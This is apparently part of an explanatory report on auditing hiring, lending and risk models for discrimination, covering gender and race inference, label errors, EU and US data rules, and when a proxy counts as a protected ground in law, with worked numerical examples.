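| Inference from a name, address or image | What a statistical pattern suggests | Direct discrimination by someone who saw only the same information; otherwise a rough substitute for self-report | Errors are more common for some people than for others |

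The right gender label for a person can change between two stages of the same decision. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, give the example of a woman named Alex. Someone who reads her name may take her for a man, while someone who meets her takes her for a woman. As with race, the tester should use the gender the decision-maker probably perceived at each stage.

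One column can also mix self-reported values with guesses. US mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) reports that if an applicant declines to answer, the lender may guess from appearance and surname. A tester who receives such a file should ask which entries are guesses and run the comparison with and without them.

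### Claimants outside the protected group

Sharon Coleman was a legal secretary and the main carer of her disabled son. She said her firm would not let her return to her old job after maternity leave, refused her the flexible hours it allowed parents of non-disabled children, and called her lazy when she asked for time off to look after him. The British statute of the time defined direct discrimination as less favourable treatment of "the disabled person", and she was not disabled herself, so she relied on the EU's Employment Equality Directive, which forbids less favourable treatment "on any of the grounds" it lists.

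The EU's highest court held in *Coleman v Attridge Law and Steve Law* (2008) that the ban on direct discrimination is not limited to people who are themselves disabled, as Disability Rights UK's *Coleman v Attridge Law & Stephen Law* reports. Lawyers call discrimination based on another person's disability "discrimination by association".

In September 2025 the court extended the principle to indirect disability discrimination. A station operator in Italy had asked for fixed working hours so that she could care for her disabled son, but her employer agreed only to temporary arrangements. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Discrimination at work* (2025), the employer must make reasonable accommodation for a parent in this position unless the burden would be disproportionate. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Bervidi* notes that the court was reaffirming its earlier decision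 in *CHEZ*, in which a shopkeeper who was not Roma challenged an electricity company's practices in a mainly Roma district.

A disability column cannot show this kind of disadvantage. Suppose that a model scores 1,000 employees for promotion and marks down anyone who has often changed shifts at short notice:

| Employees | Number | Promoted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Not disabled, caring for a disabled child | 60 | 12 | 20% |
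| All others | 900 | 450 | 50% |

If the tester divides employees by their own disability, the rates are 50% for disabled employees and 48.1% for the rest, and the model seems fine. If the tester instead separates the carers, their rate is 20% against 50% for everyone else, an impact ratio of 0.40. Every employee answered the disability question truthfully, but the employer needed to ask a different question to identify the carers.

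Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem. British law protects an applicant whom an employer wrongly takes to be Roma, and the Americans with Disabilities Act likewise covers people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled. If a manager rejects an applicant in the mistaken belief that he has epilepsy, the applicant will still tick "not disabled" on the monitoring form. The test then counts his rejection in the comparison group, which makes the disabled applicants' results look slightly better.

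### Inferring gender

When nobody has asked people their gender, researchers often infer it from names or photographs. Dong and Wang ask whether this is legitimate and, separately, whether it can produce valid measurements.

They define a gender prediction as illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which includes having others recognise it. They think every gender prediction does this to some degree. A wrong guess misgenders someone, and even a correct one treats gender as something an outsider can read from a face or name and strengthens the expectation that men and women will look or be named a certain way. Most systems also offer only two gender categories.

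Validity concerns whether a measurement captures what the researcher wants to measure. Dong and Wang illustrate it with two questions about employment:

| Label | Measuring the wage gap | Measuring bias among online recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported gender identity | Valid | Invalid |
| Perceived gender, inferred from online photographs | Invalid | Valid |

Recruiters who look at photographs react to the gender they perceive, so a label inferred by software can be closer to the cause of the discrimination than the applicant's own answer. However, a tester has to check that the software assigns the gender a recruiter would perceive. For most people, the inferred label and the applicant's answer are the same.

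Dong and Wang use a distinction from the writer Julia Serano to explain what inference misses. Traditional sexism targets women and femininity, while oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, including trans and non-binary people. Researchers can use inferred gender to measure traditional sexism, because people who harass a stranger in the street act on what they see. A non-binary person whom they take for a woman may suffer the same abuse as a woman.

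Inferred gender is generally unsuitable for measuring oppositional sexism, because software that sorts everyone into men and women has no separate group for trans or non-binary people. Dong and Wang accept, though, that a system that recognised visible departures from gender norms could measure some discrimination against people who look non-conforming.

They would permit inference only to find discrimination that researchers cannot reasonably detect in another way. One alternative is to link the data to records in which people described themselves. The US Federal Reserve did something similar in 2007 when it linked credit records to demographic data from the Social Security Administration, as Bogen and colleagues recount. If no such records exist, Dong and Wang recommend inferring a narrowly defined attribute, such as the gender that recruiters perceive from a CV. They also recommend training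 the software on recruiters' judgements and publishing only group totals.

Other researchers would not go that far. Dong and Wang cite Gautam and colleagues, who consider it unacceptable to infer real people's gender from their names. The case for an exception is strongest when no better data exists and a regulator or employer will act on the result. It is weak when researchers use face recognition to compare men's and women's screen time in films, because they could look up the cast instead.

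The label used in a discrimination claim has to match the legal ground. In Britain, inferred gender may suit a claim based on perceived sex, but it only approximates biological sex, which is what matters for indirect discrimination.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

US regulators have often had to estimate race because consumer lenders do not record it. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with data on where people live:

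P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 100%. An invented surname and neighbourhood show how it works:

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with this surname | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Members of each group who live in this area, per 100,000 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Product | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
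| Estimated probability | 28% | 64% | 8% |

The surname alone suggests a white person, but the address makes it more likely that the person is Black. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group, which is only roughly true.

In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department found that the car lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. Two years later the CFPB required Ally to send cheques from an $80 million settlement, and the agency used BISG to predict which customers should get one. Some white borrowers received money as a result.

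The mistake shows why a method that works for groups can fail for individuals. Among 100 people with the invented surname and address, about 64 are likely to be Black, but nobody knows which 64. A tester can still estimate average prices by counting each person as 0.64 of a Black borrower and 0.28 of a white one. But a cheque has to go to a whole person, and if all 100 people received one, about 36 of the recipients would not be Black.

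For the same reason, a tester should not assign each person their most likely race, which would put all 100 in the Black group. Dong and Wang cite research showing that estimates based on the probabilities come closer to results from self-reported data. Using the probabilities works only if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 64% of the people given a 64% probability of being Black are Black.

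The method also makes errors that averaging does not remove. It tends to miss Black people with common surnames who live in mostly white areas, and lenders may treat them differently from Black people elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues add that the method's predictions could become less accurate as patterns of segregation in housing and marriage change.

Companies and politicians who wanted to curb the CFPB's powers attacked its use of BISG as statistically invalid. Dong and Wang warn that rejecting all inference would help such opponents and leave some discrimination undetected. Their warning is a reason to take the method seriously, but a regulator can show that the estimates in a particular case are accurate only by checking them against a sample of borrowers who have stated their race.

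### How wrong labels change the impact ratio

Random errors make two groups look more alike. Suppose that groups A and B have 500 members each, and that a model selects 50% of A and 40% of B. The impact ratio is 0.80. Now suppose that a clerk swaps the labels of 10% of each group at random:

- The column for A contains 450 members of A, of whom 225 were selected, and 50 members of B, of whom 20 were selected. The measured rate is 245/500, or 49%.
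- The column for B contains 450 members of B, of whom 180 were selected, and 50 members of A, of whom 25 were selected. The measured rate is 205/500, or 41%.

The impact ratio rises to 0.84, although the model has not changed. For two groups of equal size with the same share e of wrong labels, the general rule is:

Measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

With 10% of labels wrong, the measured gap shrinks by a fifth, from 10 percentage points to 8. This can matter near a threshold. If the model had selected 38% of group B, the true ratio would be 0.76, a warning sign under the four-fifths rule, but the measured ratio would be 0.803, just above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

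The effect is larger when one group is small. Suppose A has 900 members and B has 100, with the original selection rates of 50% and 40%. Swapping 10% of the labels in each group records 90 members of A as B and 10 members of B as A, so half of the 180 people labelled B belong to A. The measured selection rates become 49.9% and 45%, and the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

A tester who knows the error rate can correct for random mistakes. In the example with equal groups, dividing the measured 8-point gap by 0.8 gives the true gap of 10 points. The tester could estimate the error rate by asking a sample of people to describe themselves.

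When errors are not random, the measured gap can shrink, grow or even change direction. It depends on who has the wrong label and how the model treated them. The table returns to two groups of 500 and compares the random swap with two cases in which 100 members of B end up in A's column:

| Labels | Measured rate for A | Measured rate for B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 250/500 (50%) | 200/500 (40%) | 0.80 |
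| 10% of each group swapped at random | 245/500 (49%) | 205/500 (41%) | 0.84 |
| 100 members of B in A's column, 50 of them selected | 300/600 (50%) | 150/400 (37.5%) | 0.75 |
| 100 members of B in A's column, 20 of them selected | 270/600 (45%) | 180/400 (45%) | 1.00 |

The ratio of 0.75 could arise if the 100 people had names typical of group A and recruiters treated them like members of A. The ratio would then be correct for how recruiters treated people with names typical of B, but it would exaggerate the gap in how members of B fared. Whether the labels are wrong therefore depends on which of the two the ratio is used to measure.

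The ratio of 1.00 is more worrying because the people recorded in the wrong group are the ones the model treated worst. This could happen with self-report if members of B who expected discrimination hid their membership. Dong and Wang note that voluntary questions about sexual orientation give a biased sample because some people are reluctant to answer.

Such errors can be much more common for some groups than for others. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) reproduces 2019 results for four commercial services that guessed gender from photographs. On average, the services were right for 98.3% of people whose photographs carried the hashtag "woman" and 97.6% of those tagged "man", but for only 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. They could not classify non-binary people. Current products may be more accurate, but a photograph does not show how someone identifies.

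Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct the gender a system assigns them, as they can when another person misgenders them. This would help when the user is present, but not when an auditor is working through old application photographs and cannot contact the applicants.

The correction formula does not work for these uneven errors. The tester should instead compare the selection rates of correctly and wrongly labelled people in the sample of people who described themselves. If the rates differ, a single error rate cannot correct the result.

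### Limits on collecting sensitive data

Asking people directly would avoid many of these errors, but privacy law restricts it. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health, and sex life or sexual orientation (listed in the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*). Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so an employer still needs a legal basis to record them but does not have to satisfy the stricter rules.

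The restriction also covers inferred sensitive attributes. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the special rules apply to data that reveals such information indirectly. The case concerned an online declaration of interests that named an official's partner and so could disclose his sexual orientation.

The EU's AI Act contains an exception for detecting and correcting bias. At first it covered only providers (the companies that develop AI systems) of systems the act classes as high-risk, such as hiring tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers (the organisations that use the systems) and to other AI systems and models. The changes have applied since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

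The main dispute during the reform was about how badly an organisation must need the data. The European Commission had proposed an ordinary test of necessity. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the test strict, the National Law Review reports. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that they did. An organisation may now process special categories of data for this purpose only where "strictly necessary", and it must meet six conditions:

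- It cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not let other parties receive or see the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
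- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The conditions protect applicants, but some make testing harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent an employer from giving the labels to an independent auditor, unless the auditor works under the employer's control. Because the employer must delete the labels, it may have to collect them again to retest the model a year later, and it may have less evidence if a rejected applicant sues.

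For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits testing but expressly does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for these systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. Providers may already use the exception to prepare. Discrimination law, however, already applies to employers' decisions.

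Britain is not bound by the AI Act. Its Data Protection Act 2018 has a broader exception that lets organisations use data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, though not to make decisions about particular people.

US rules on recording race and sex vary by sector. When Bogen and colleagues reviewed them in 2020, consumer lenders, unlike mortgage lenders, could generally record these attributes only to test themselves for discrimination. Regulators had feared that lenders would misuse the data. Supporters of wider collection replied that this had not happened in mortgage lending, but the Federal Reserve kept the restriction in 2003. The fear was reasonable when a loan officer could see an applicant's race on the form, but it is less convincing when the lender can store the answer where neither staff nor the model can access it.

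### Merging and dropping groups

Once the labels are in place, the tester has to sort them into groups. Fairness researchers usually use only two. Simson and colleagues examined how 69 papers handled race in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The race column has six values: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other.

Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 of the papers had processed the column. One paper kept all six groups, 38 discarded some of the defendants, most often everyone who was not African-American or Caucasian, and 20 merged groups. Two groups remained in 53 of the 59 papers. The main survey covers papers published up to 2021, but a check of papers from 2023 found largely the same practices.

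Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers drop or merge groups because many methods are easier to use and compare with two groups. Small groups also give unstable results. But whether researchers drop or merge a group changes the results for the others. Suppose a risk model gives a favourable score to 200 of 500 Black defendants (40%), 240 of 400 white defendants (60%) and 40 of 100 Hispanic defendants (40%). If the researcher drops the Hispanic defendants, the impact ratio for Black defendants is 0.67. If the researcher merges them with white defendants as "other", that group's rate falls to 56% and the ratio rises to 0.71. Neither version shows that Hispanic defendants do as badly as Black defendants.

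Such choices can also affect which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues tested this with the Bank dataset, which records a Portuguese bank's telephone campaign to sell savings deposits and is used to predict which customers will take one. Nine papers had used the dataset, preparing it in seven different ways. They used different versions of the file and treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute. Those that used age split it in three ways, one of which put customers aged 25 to 59 in one group and everyone else in the other.

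Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven versions and ranked them by F1 score and by equalised odds difference. The F1 score measures how well a model finds the customers who say yes without wrongly flagging too many others. The equalised odds difference measures how far a model's rates of correct and mistaken positive predictions differ between groups. They then used correlations to check whether the rankings agreed across versions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

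The average correlation was 0.75 for performance and 0.04 for fairness. A developer choosing the most accurate model would make a similar choice with any version of the data, but the fairest model in one version could be among the least fair in another.

Part of this is unsurprising, since a model that treats age groups alike may not treat married and single people alike. The models' fairness scores were also closer together on average than their performance scores, so chance may have changed their ranking more easily. But most of the papers used age, and a reader who saw only "Bank dataset, protected attribute: age" would not know which age split produced the result.

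Some of these groups would also make little sense in a discrimination claim. Few applicants aged 62 would want to be grouped with 22-year-olds, whom the employer may have rejected for different reasons. Merging can still be appropriate when it is done because the challenged rule affects several groups in the same way, not because of their size. British law, for instance, allows people of several nationalities to claim together as non-British.

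### Choosing the comparator and the applicant pool

In a typical fairness test, the pool is everyone in the file, and the comparison group is everyone with the other value in the attribute column. In EU courts, the rule the claimant challenges determines who belongs in the comparison. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, trace this approach to the European Court of Justice's ruling in *Allonby* (2004). A challenge to a national law may call for figures on the national workforce, while a challenge to a company's pay scheme usually calls for figures on its own staff.

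For a hiring model, the parties may disagree about whether to count everyone who applied or only those who were qualified. Suppose that a warehouse requires a forklift licence and then uses a model to rank the applicants who have one:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 | |
| Licence holders | 200 | 100 | |
| Share with a licence | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Selected | 80 | 38 | |
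| Selected, as a share of all applicants | 20% | 9.5% | 0.48 |
| Selected, as a share of licence holders | 40% | 38% | 0.95 |

A woman without a licence would challenge the licence requirement, so the relevant pool is all 800 applicants and the ratio is 0.50. The warehouse would have to justify the requirement. A woman with a licence who ranked low would challenge the model's scoring, so her pool is the 300 licence holders, where the ratio of 0.95 gives her little support. A tester whose file contains only licence holders would miss the larger disparity.

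The pool can also extend beyond the applicants. If an employer advertises a job online and the platform shows the advert mostly to men, many women will never apply. Wachter and colleagues point out that for a company such as Amazon, one could argue for a global pool, a pool of actual applicants, or a pool of only qualified applicants.

The choice of comparator can be just as contested. A claimant alleging direct discrimination can often use a hypothetical comparator, but in some cases about ethnic origin the EU court has required a "specific concrete comparison". In *Maniero* (2018), a German foundation offered scholarships only to people who had passed Germany's first state law examination. A man with a law degree from outside the EU said this was indirect ethnic discrimination. The court compared people who had passed the examination with people who had not, and found no evidence that the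 rule affected one ethnic group more than others.

Wachter and colleagues contrast this with a Swedish labour court, which accepted that a language requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, but found the requirement justified. The EU court came closer to the Swedish view in its 2025 judgment on Danish housing, under which the disadvantage no longer has to fall on a single ethnic origin. This makes it easier for a tester to defend a comparison between one majority group and several minorities.

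EU law also has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Wachter and colleagues collected the phrases the court has used, such as "considerably more" and "far more". When judges have relied on figures, they have often looked at the make-up of the disadvantaged group. The court has found a presumption of sex discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the people affected. An adviser to the court suggested in 1995 that 60% would probably be too low.

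That statistic can support a different conclusion from the impact ratio. In the warehouse example, 300 women and 200 men have no licence, so women make up exactly 60% of the people the requirement excludes, and the case looks weak by the adviser's standard. But the court has also asked whether a considerably smaller percentage of women than men can satisfy a rule. The case looks much stronger on that question, because women are only half as likely as men to meet the requirement. A smaller gap may also be enough if it has persisted for a long time.

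Wachter and colleagues conclude that judges have to make these choices case by case and that software cannot make them in advance. They also warn that companies could choose whichever test makes their system look best. An employer cannot wait for a judgment before testing its model. To avoid choosing a test for its favourable result, the tester should write down each rule that an applicant might challenge, with its pool and comparator, before seeing any results. If another pool is also reasonable, the report should include the result for that pool too.

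## Judging when a proxy counts as the legal ground

Once testers have formed the groups and chosen the pool, they can measure the size of the gap a model produces, but they also need to know which features cause it to judge whether it could be direct or indirect discrimination. The answer depends on whether a court would treat one of those features as the legal ground itself or only as something that often goes with it.

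### Why deleting the column does not remove the gap

Developers often try to prevent discrimination by removing the protected attribute from a model's inputs, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), this does not work, because other features contain the same information. A name on a CV can reveal gender, as can many small clues in a browsing history.

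*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) imagines a bank whose model has no data on skin colour but learns that people in one postcode often default on loans. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there harms people of that origin. Suppose that 1,000 people apply from two areas, and that the model looks only at the area:

| | Group A | Group B | Approval rate |
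|---|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | 50 | 80% |
| South | 100 | 350 | 40% |
| Approved in total | 440 of 600 (73.3%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | |

The impact ratio is 0.61, although the bank treats A and B identically within each area. The whole gap comes from where people live.

The bank could delete the postcode too, but the model may then use another substitute. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) describes an insurer's model that has no access to genetic test results or family history. If genetic risk predicts claims, the model will infer that risk from data such as television viewing, spending and location. Removing the obvious proxies leaves the insurer with proxies that are harder to recognise.

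A company can also exploit this on purpose. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company that finds that 90% of the people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. It could turn these people away and claim it had never considered skin colour.

### What the legal label changes

If a court treats the postcode as equivalent to ethnic origin, the bank has discriminated directly and can almost never justify it. If the court finds only that the postcode correlates with ethnic origin, the claim is for indirect discrimination, and the bank can try to justify using the postcode to avoid bad loans.

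Predictive accuracy helps a defendant only against an allegation of indirect discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps predict insurance claims. An insurer that relied on part-time work, which is more common among women, could still use claims data to defend doing so.

Real systems have mostly been classified as indirect discrimination. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines how DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, selected students for checks. It classifies the process as indirect discrimination because a neutral practice disproportionately disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background.

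### Exact correspondence in Britain

British courts treat a proxy as the ground itself if the two correspond exactly. The leading case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people into its swimming pool free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 therefore had to pay when a woman of 61 did not. The rule did not mention sex, but the House of Lords held that it discriminated directly against men.

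*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that the correspondence has to be exact in only one direction. Everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group, but the group can include people it does not disadvantage. The pool's rule, for example, did not affect men of 40 or 70 differently from women of the same age.

Under this test, the bank's use of postcode does not count as use of ethnic origin, because the 100 members of group A in the South face the same low approval rate as their neighbours. Weerts and colleagues think the test works well when a proxy comes from an openly discriminatory rule, such as the unequal pension ages, and less well when it comes from social conditions. Segregation may leave a district 95% Roma, but it rarely makes district and ethnic origin correspond exactly.

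A court can also find direct discrimination without exact correspondence if the protected characteristic influenced the decision-maker, consciously or not. In the example of the company that turned away a group of drivers, the correspondence is not exact because 10% of the group do not have dark skin. The company would still be liable if a claimant could prove that skin colour influenced its choice of that group. This approach is hard to apply to a model that nobody designed to discriminate. Weerts and colleagues leave it aside because judges have developed it by intuition and have set no clear test that a programmer could translate into code.

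### The looser EU approach

The EU court asks whether a criterion is "inextricably" or "inseparably" linked to the ground, and it has accepted inexact links. In *Maruko* (2008), a German pension scheme refused a survivor's pension to a man whose registered partner had died, because the scheme paid only spouses. Same-sex couples could not marry in Germany at the time. The court held that the refusal was direct discrimination based on sexual orientation if German law placed registered partners in a situation comparable to that of spouses.

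A rule that favours spouses also excludes unmarried straight couples, but it mattered that no same-sex couple could meet the condition. Weerts and colleagues conclude that a credit model that uses marriage as a predictor discriminates directly where same-sex couples cannot marry. Using the same predictor would have a different legal meaning in a country where they can.

*WABE* (2021) concerned religious dress at work. The court held that a ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs does not discriminate directly, since "every person may have a religion or belief". But a ban on only conspicuous, large signs is liable to discriminate directly, because some religions require a large sign such as a headscarf, even though someone might also wear a large sign for political reasons. An employer who bans both small crosses and headscarves is therefore legally safer than one who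 bans only headscarves and other large items.

In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six to seven metres high in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and under two metres high elsewhere. The company said it was preventing tampering. The court left the final decision to the Bulgarian authorities, but said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. De Vries and Ganty point out that this holds even if some of the people affected do not belong to the targeted group. Under EU law, a district can therefore count as a proxy for ethnic origin even if not every household shares that origin, provided the evidence shows that ethnic origin was the reason for singling out the district.

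The Court of Justice of the European Union continued in this direction in its 2025 judgment on Danish public housing. It accepted that a criterion can be based on ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic origins, and it took a broad view of less favourable treatment. A higher risk of losing one's home is enough, and offensive labels in a law can count too. This suggests that a worse risk score from a model could be less favourable treatment even before anyone acts on it.

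The court then explained how to assess the law as indirect discrimination, in case the Danish judges found no direct discrimination. De Vries and Ganty find this step confusing. They ask which ethnic group would suffer the particular disadvantage if the "non-Western" criterion does not distinguish people by ethnic origin.

In the Helsingør case, Denmark's Supreme Court treated the criterion as neutral, so the tenants could win only by proving a disadvantage in practice, and they failed to do so. Claimants who expect to argue that a proxy is the ground itself should also collect figures on who was affected, in case a court treats the proxy as neutral.

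### Intent in the United States

US law generally treats a proxy as disparate treatment only if someone chose it because of its link with a protected class. The classic case is redlining. After laws banned racial discrimination in lending and insurance, many firms refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods and gave other reasons, though in many cases the real reason was race.

*Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) also concerned pensions, but it contrasts with the swimming pool case. A company dismissed an older worker shortly before his pension rights took effect. Those rights depended on years of service, which the US Supreme Court considered "analytically distinct" from age, even though older workers tend to have served longer. The court added that pension status could be a proxy for age if an employer targeted employees with that status because it assumed they were likely to be older.

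The law tied Eastleigh's pension rule to sex, whereas the pension in *Hazen Paper* depended on years of service, and a worker of 35 could have served longer than a colleague of 60. A British court might therefore also have found no exact correspondence with age in *Hazen Paper*. The British and US approaches differ when the link is tight but unintended. Exact correspondence is enough in Britain, while a US claimant would usually need evidence of intent or an explicit classification.

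A model that finds a proxy by itself provides no such evidence. Prince and Schwarcz therefore classify unintentional proxy discrimination as disparate impact. Disparate impact claims are generally unavailable under state insurance laws, and federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact rules.

Fagan (2025) argues in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* that US law has no clear test for proxy variables. For example, a lender can ignore race but reject applicants because they attended a particular high school. He proposes that a decision tool should meet the constitutional standard of narrow tailoring when it has the weakest total proxy power, and that lawmakers could cap that power as courts learn more. A cap would give developers a numerical target, but a low total can hide one value that identifies a protected group almost perfectly.

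### Measuring how well a feature reveals the ground

Weerts and colleagues turn the European case law into two tests. The first, proxy capacity, measures how well a feature can reveal the protected characteristic. The second, proxy use, measures whether the model relies on that feature in a way that treats someone less favourably. They argue that a proxy discriminates directly only if it passes both tests. A photograph shows skin colour, for example, but a program that uses photographs to check whether people are wearing helmets may never use that information.

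They illustrate the first test with the 48,842 people in the Adult dataset. They use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about another. For sex S and another column R:

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

H(S) is the uncertainty about a person's sex before looking at R, and H(S | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(S) is the sum of −p × ln p over the two sexes, where p is each sex's share of the dataset. If R contains no information about sex, H(S) and H(S | R) are equal and the score is 0.

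The column "relationship", which gives a person's relationship to the householder, has the highest score for sex, at 0.271. Marital status scores 0.112 and occupation 0.099. Weerts and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but their counts produce 0.271 only with natural logarithms. The maximum is then 0.635, the initial uncertainty about sex, so the relationship column removes about 43% of that uncertainty, more than a scale from 0 to 1 would suggest.

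Even 43% understates how much some of the entries reveal:

| Relationship | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 | 0.005% |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 | 99.9% |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 | 76.6% |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 | 46.7% |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 | 45.8% |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 | 44.5% |

The score averages over all six values, but "Husband" and "Wife" reveal sex almost perfectly, while "Own child" reveals very little. The averaging matters legally because a proxy can cover only part of a protected group, as the pool's rule did with men aged 60 to 64. A tester who discarded every column with a score below 0.3 would miss a value that identifies 60% of the men in the dataset. Inspecting the counts for each value is safer.

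Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring a deterministic link, so even a strong statistical link is not enough. Courts often look for a deterministic link by asking a "but for" question. A man of 61 would have reached pension age but for his sex, and the woman in *Dekker* could not have been pregnant but for hers. "Husband" also meets this condition because the word depends on sex, and but for his sex, a husband would appear in the data as a wife.

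Weerts and colleagues ask for an explanation as well as a correlation, and the link between birth in Laos and race illustrates why. All 23 people in the dataset who were born in Laos have the race entry "Asian-Pac-Islander", so birth in Laos looks like another perfect proxy. Weerts and colleagues expect a court to be sceptical, partly because the group is so small. Chance does not plausibly explain the pattern, since only about 1% of the people born in the United States have that entry. But 23 people are too few to establish that the link has no exceptions, as the 95% confidence interval for the true share starts at about 85%.

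Their other, stronger reason is that nobody can say a person born in Laos would have been born elsewhere but for their race. The EU court had also held in *Jyske Finans* that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. A model that gave lower scores to people born in Laos could still discriminate indirectly, so the tester should record the pattern even if country of birth fails this test.

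The requirement of a deterministic link is Weerts and colleagues' own reading. They say that no court has stated it explicitly. *CHEZ* is hard to reconcile with it, because being Roma does not by itself determine that someone lives in a Roma district. They propose their tests for finding warning signs in a model and caution that passing them does not prove the model is lawful.

### Proxies built from several features

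Two harmless-looking columns can form a proxy together. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job:

| Applicants | Men | Women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| This school, left before the change | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| This school, left after the change | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Other schools, left before that year | 190 | 250 | 43% |
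| Other schools, left after that year | 230 | 230 | 50% |

The school alone is a fairly weak clue to sex, since 80 of its 100 former pupils in the pool are men. The leaving year alone is no clue, because 250 men and 250 women left school before the change. But everyone who attended this school before the change is a man. A tester who checked one column at a time would discard the leaving year as irrelevant.

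It also matters whether the model penalises or favours the combination. If it marks down the 60 older pupils, everyone it disadvantages in this way is a man, which fits the British test. If it favours them, all 500 women and 440 of the men lose out. Weerts and colleagues say that a requirement only men can satisfy would still be directly discriminatory. *Maruko* supports them, but a British court that required exact correspondence among those who lose out might disagree.

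A tester can find such combinations by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the deployed model's features. If a simple decision tree can pick out a group of men from their school and leaving year, the deployed model could too. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model for the check as for the decision, because a simpler one may miss patterns that the deployed model can use. The tester should then look for groups in which the prediction is nearly always right, since an average accuracy score can hide them, as mutual information did.

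In 2024 they could not say how many features the courts would be willing to combine. In the Danish housing judgment, the court has since accepted a combination of facts about birthplace and nationality, which partly answers the question. But a statute had combined those facts openly, so a claimant could point to its wording. It is less certain that a court would accept a combination of 40 features found only by a computer search.

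Such searches also produce false alarms. Suppose an employer has 320 applicants, half of them women, and 20 yes-or-no features for each applicant. There are 15,504 ways to choose five features, and each choice divides the applicants into 32 groups of ten people on average, which makes 496,128 groups in total. If each group contained exactly ten people and no feature had anything to do with sex, about 970 groups would still be all men or all women.

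Checking the results on new applicants removes most of these coincidences. If each of the 970 groups received ten new members at random, only about one would still contain only one sex. The tester should then ask why any remaining combination reveals the characteristic. For the boys' school, the admissions policy explains it. If nobody can think of a reason, the pattern may still be coincidence.

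### Testing whether the model uses the proxy

A model may not use a perfect proxy even when its inputs include one, for instance because other features predict the outcome better. A tester can check by changing the proxy in a person's file, leaving everything else the same and running the model again. Suppose a lender approves scores of 600 or more and a married woman scores 592. If replacing "Wife" with "Husband" raises her score to 604, she was refused the loan because of that entry. If another woman's score rises from 640 to 652, she would have received the loan either way, but she may still have a complaint if the score also determines her interest rate.

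Weerts and colleagues take the threshold from British case law, under which the protected characteristic must have had a significant influence on the result. The proxy does not have to be the main reason. Judges have not defined "significant" as a number of points or a percentage, so a tester should report the size of the change and how many decisions it reverses.

Courts also distinguish the reason for a decision from the background to it. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a female employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job but for being a woman. The tribunal found that the reason was the breakdown of the relationship and rejected her claim of direct sex discrimination. A "but for" test can therefore treat too many causes as reasons for a decision.

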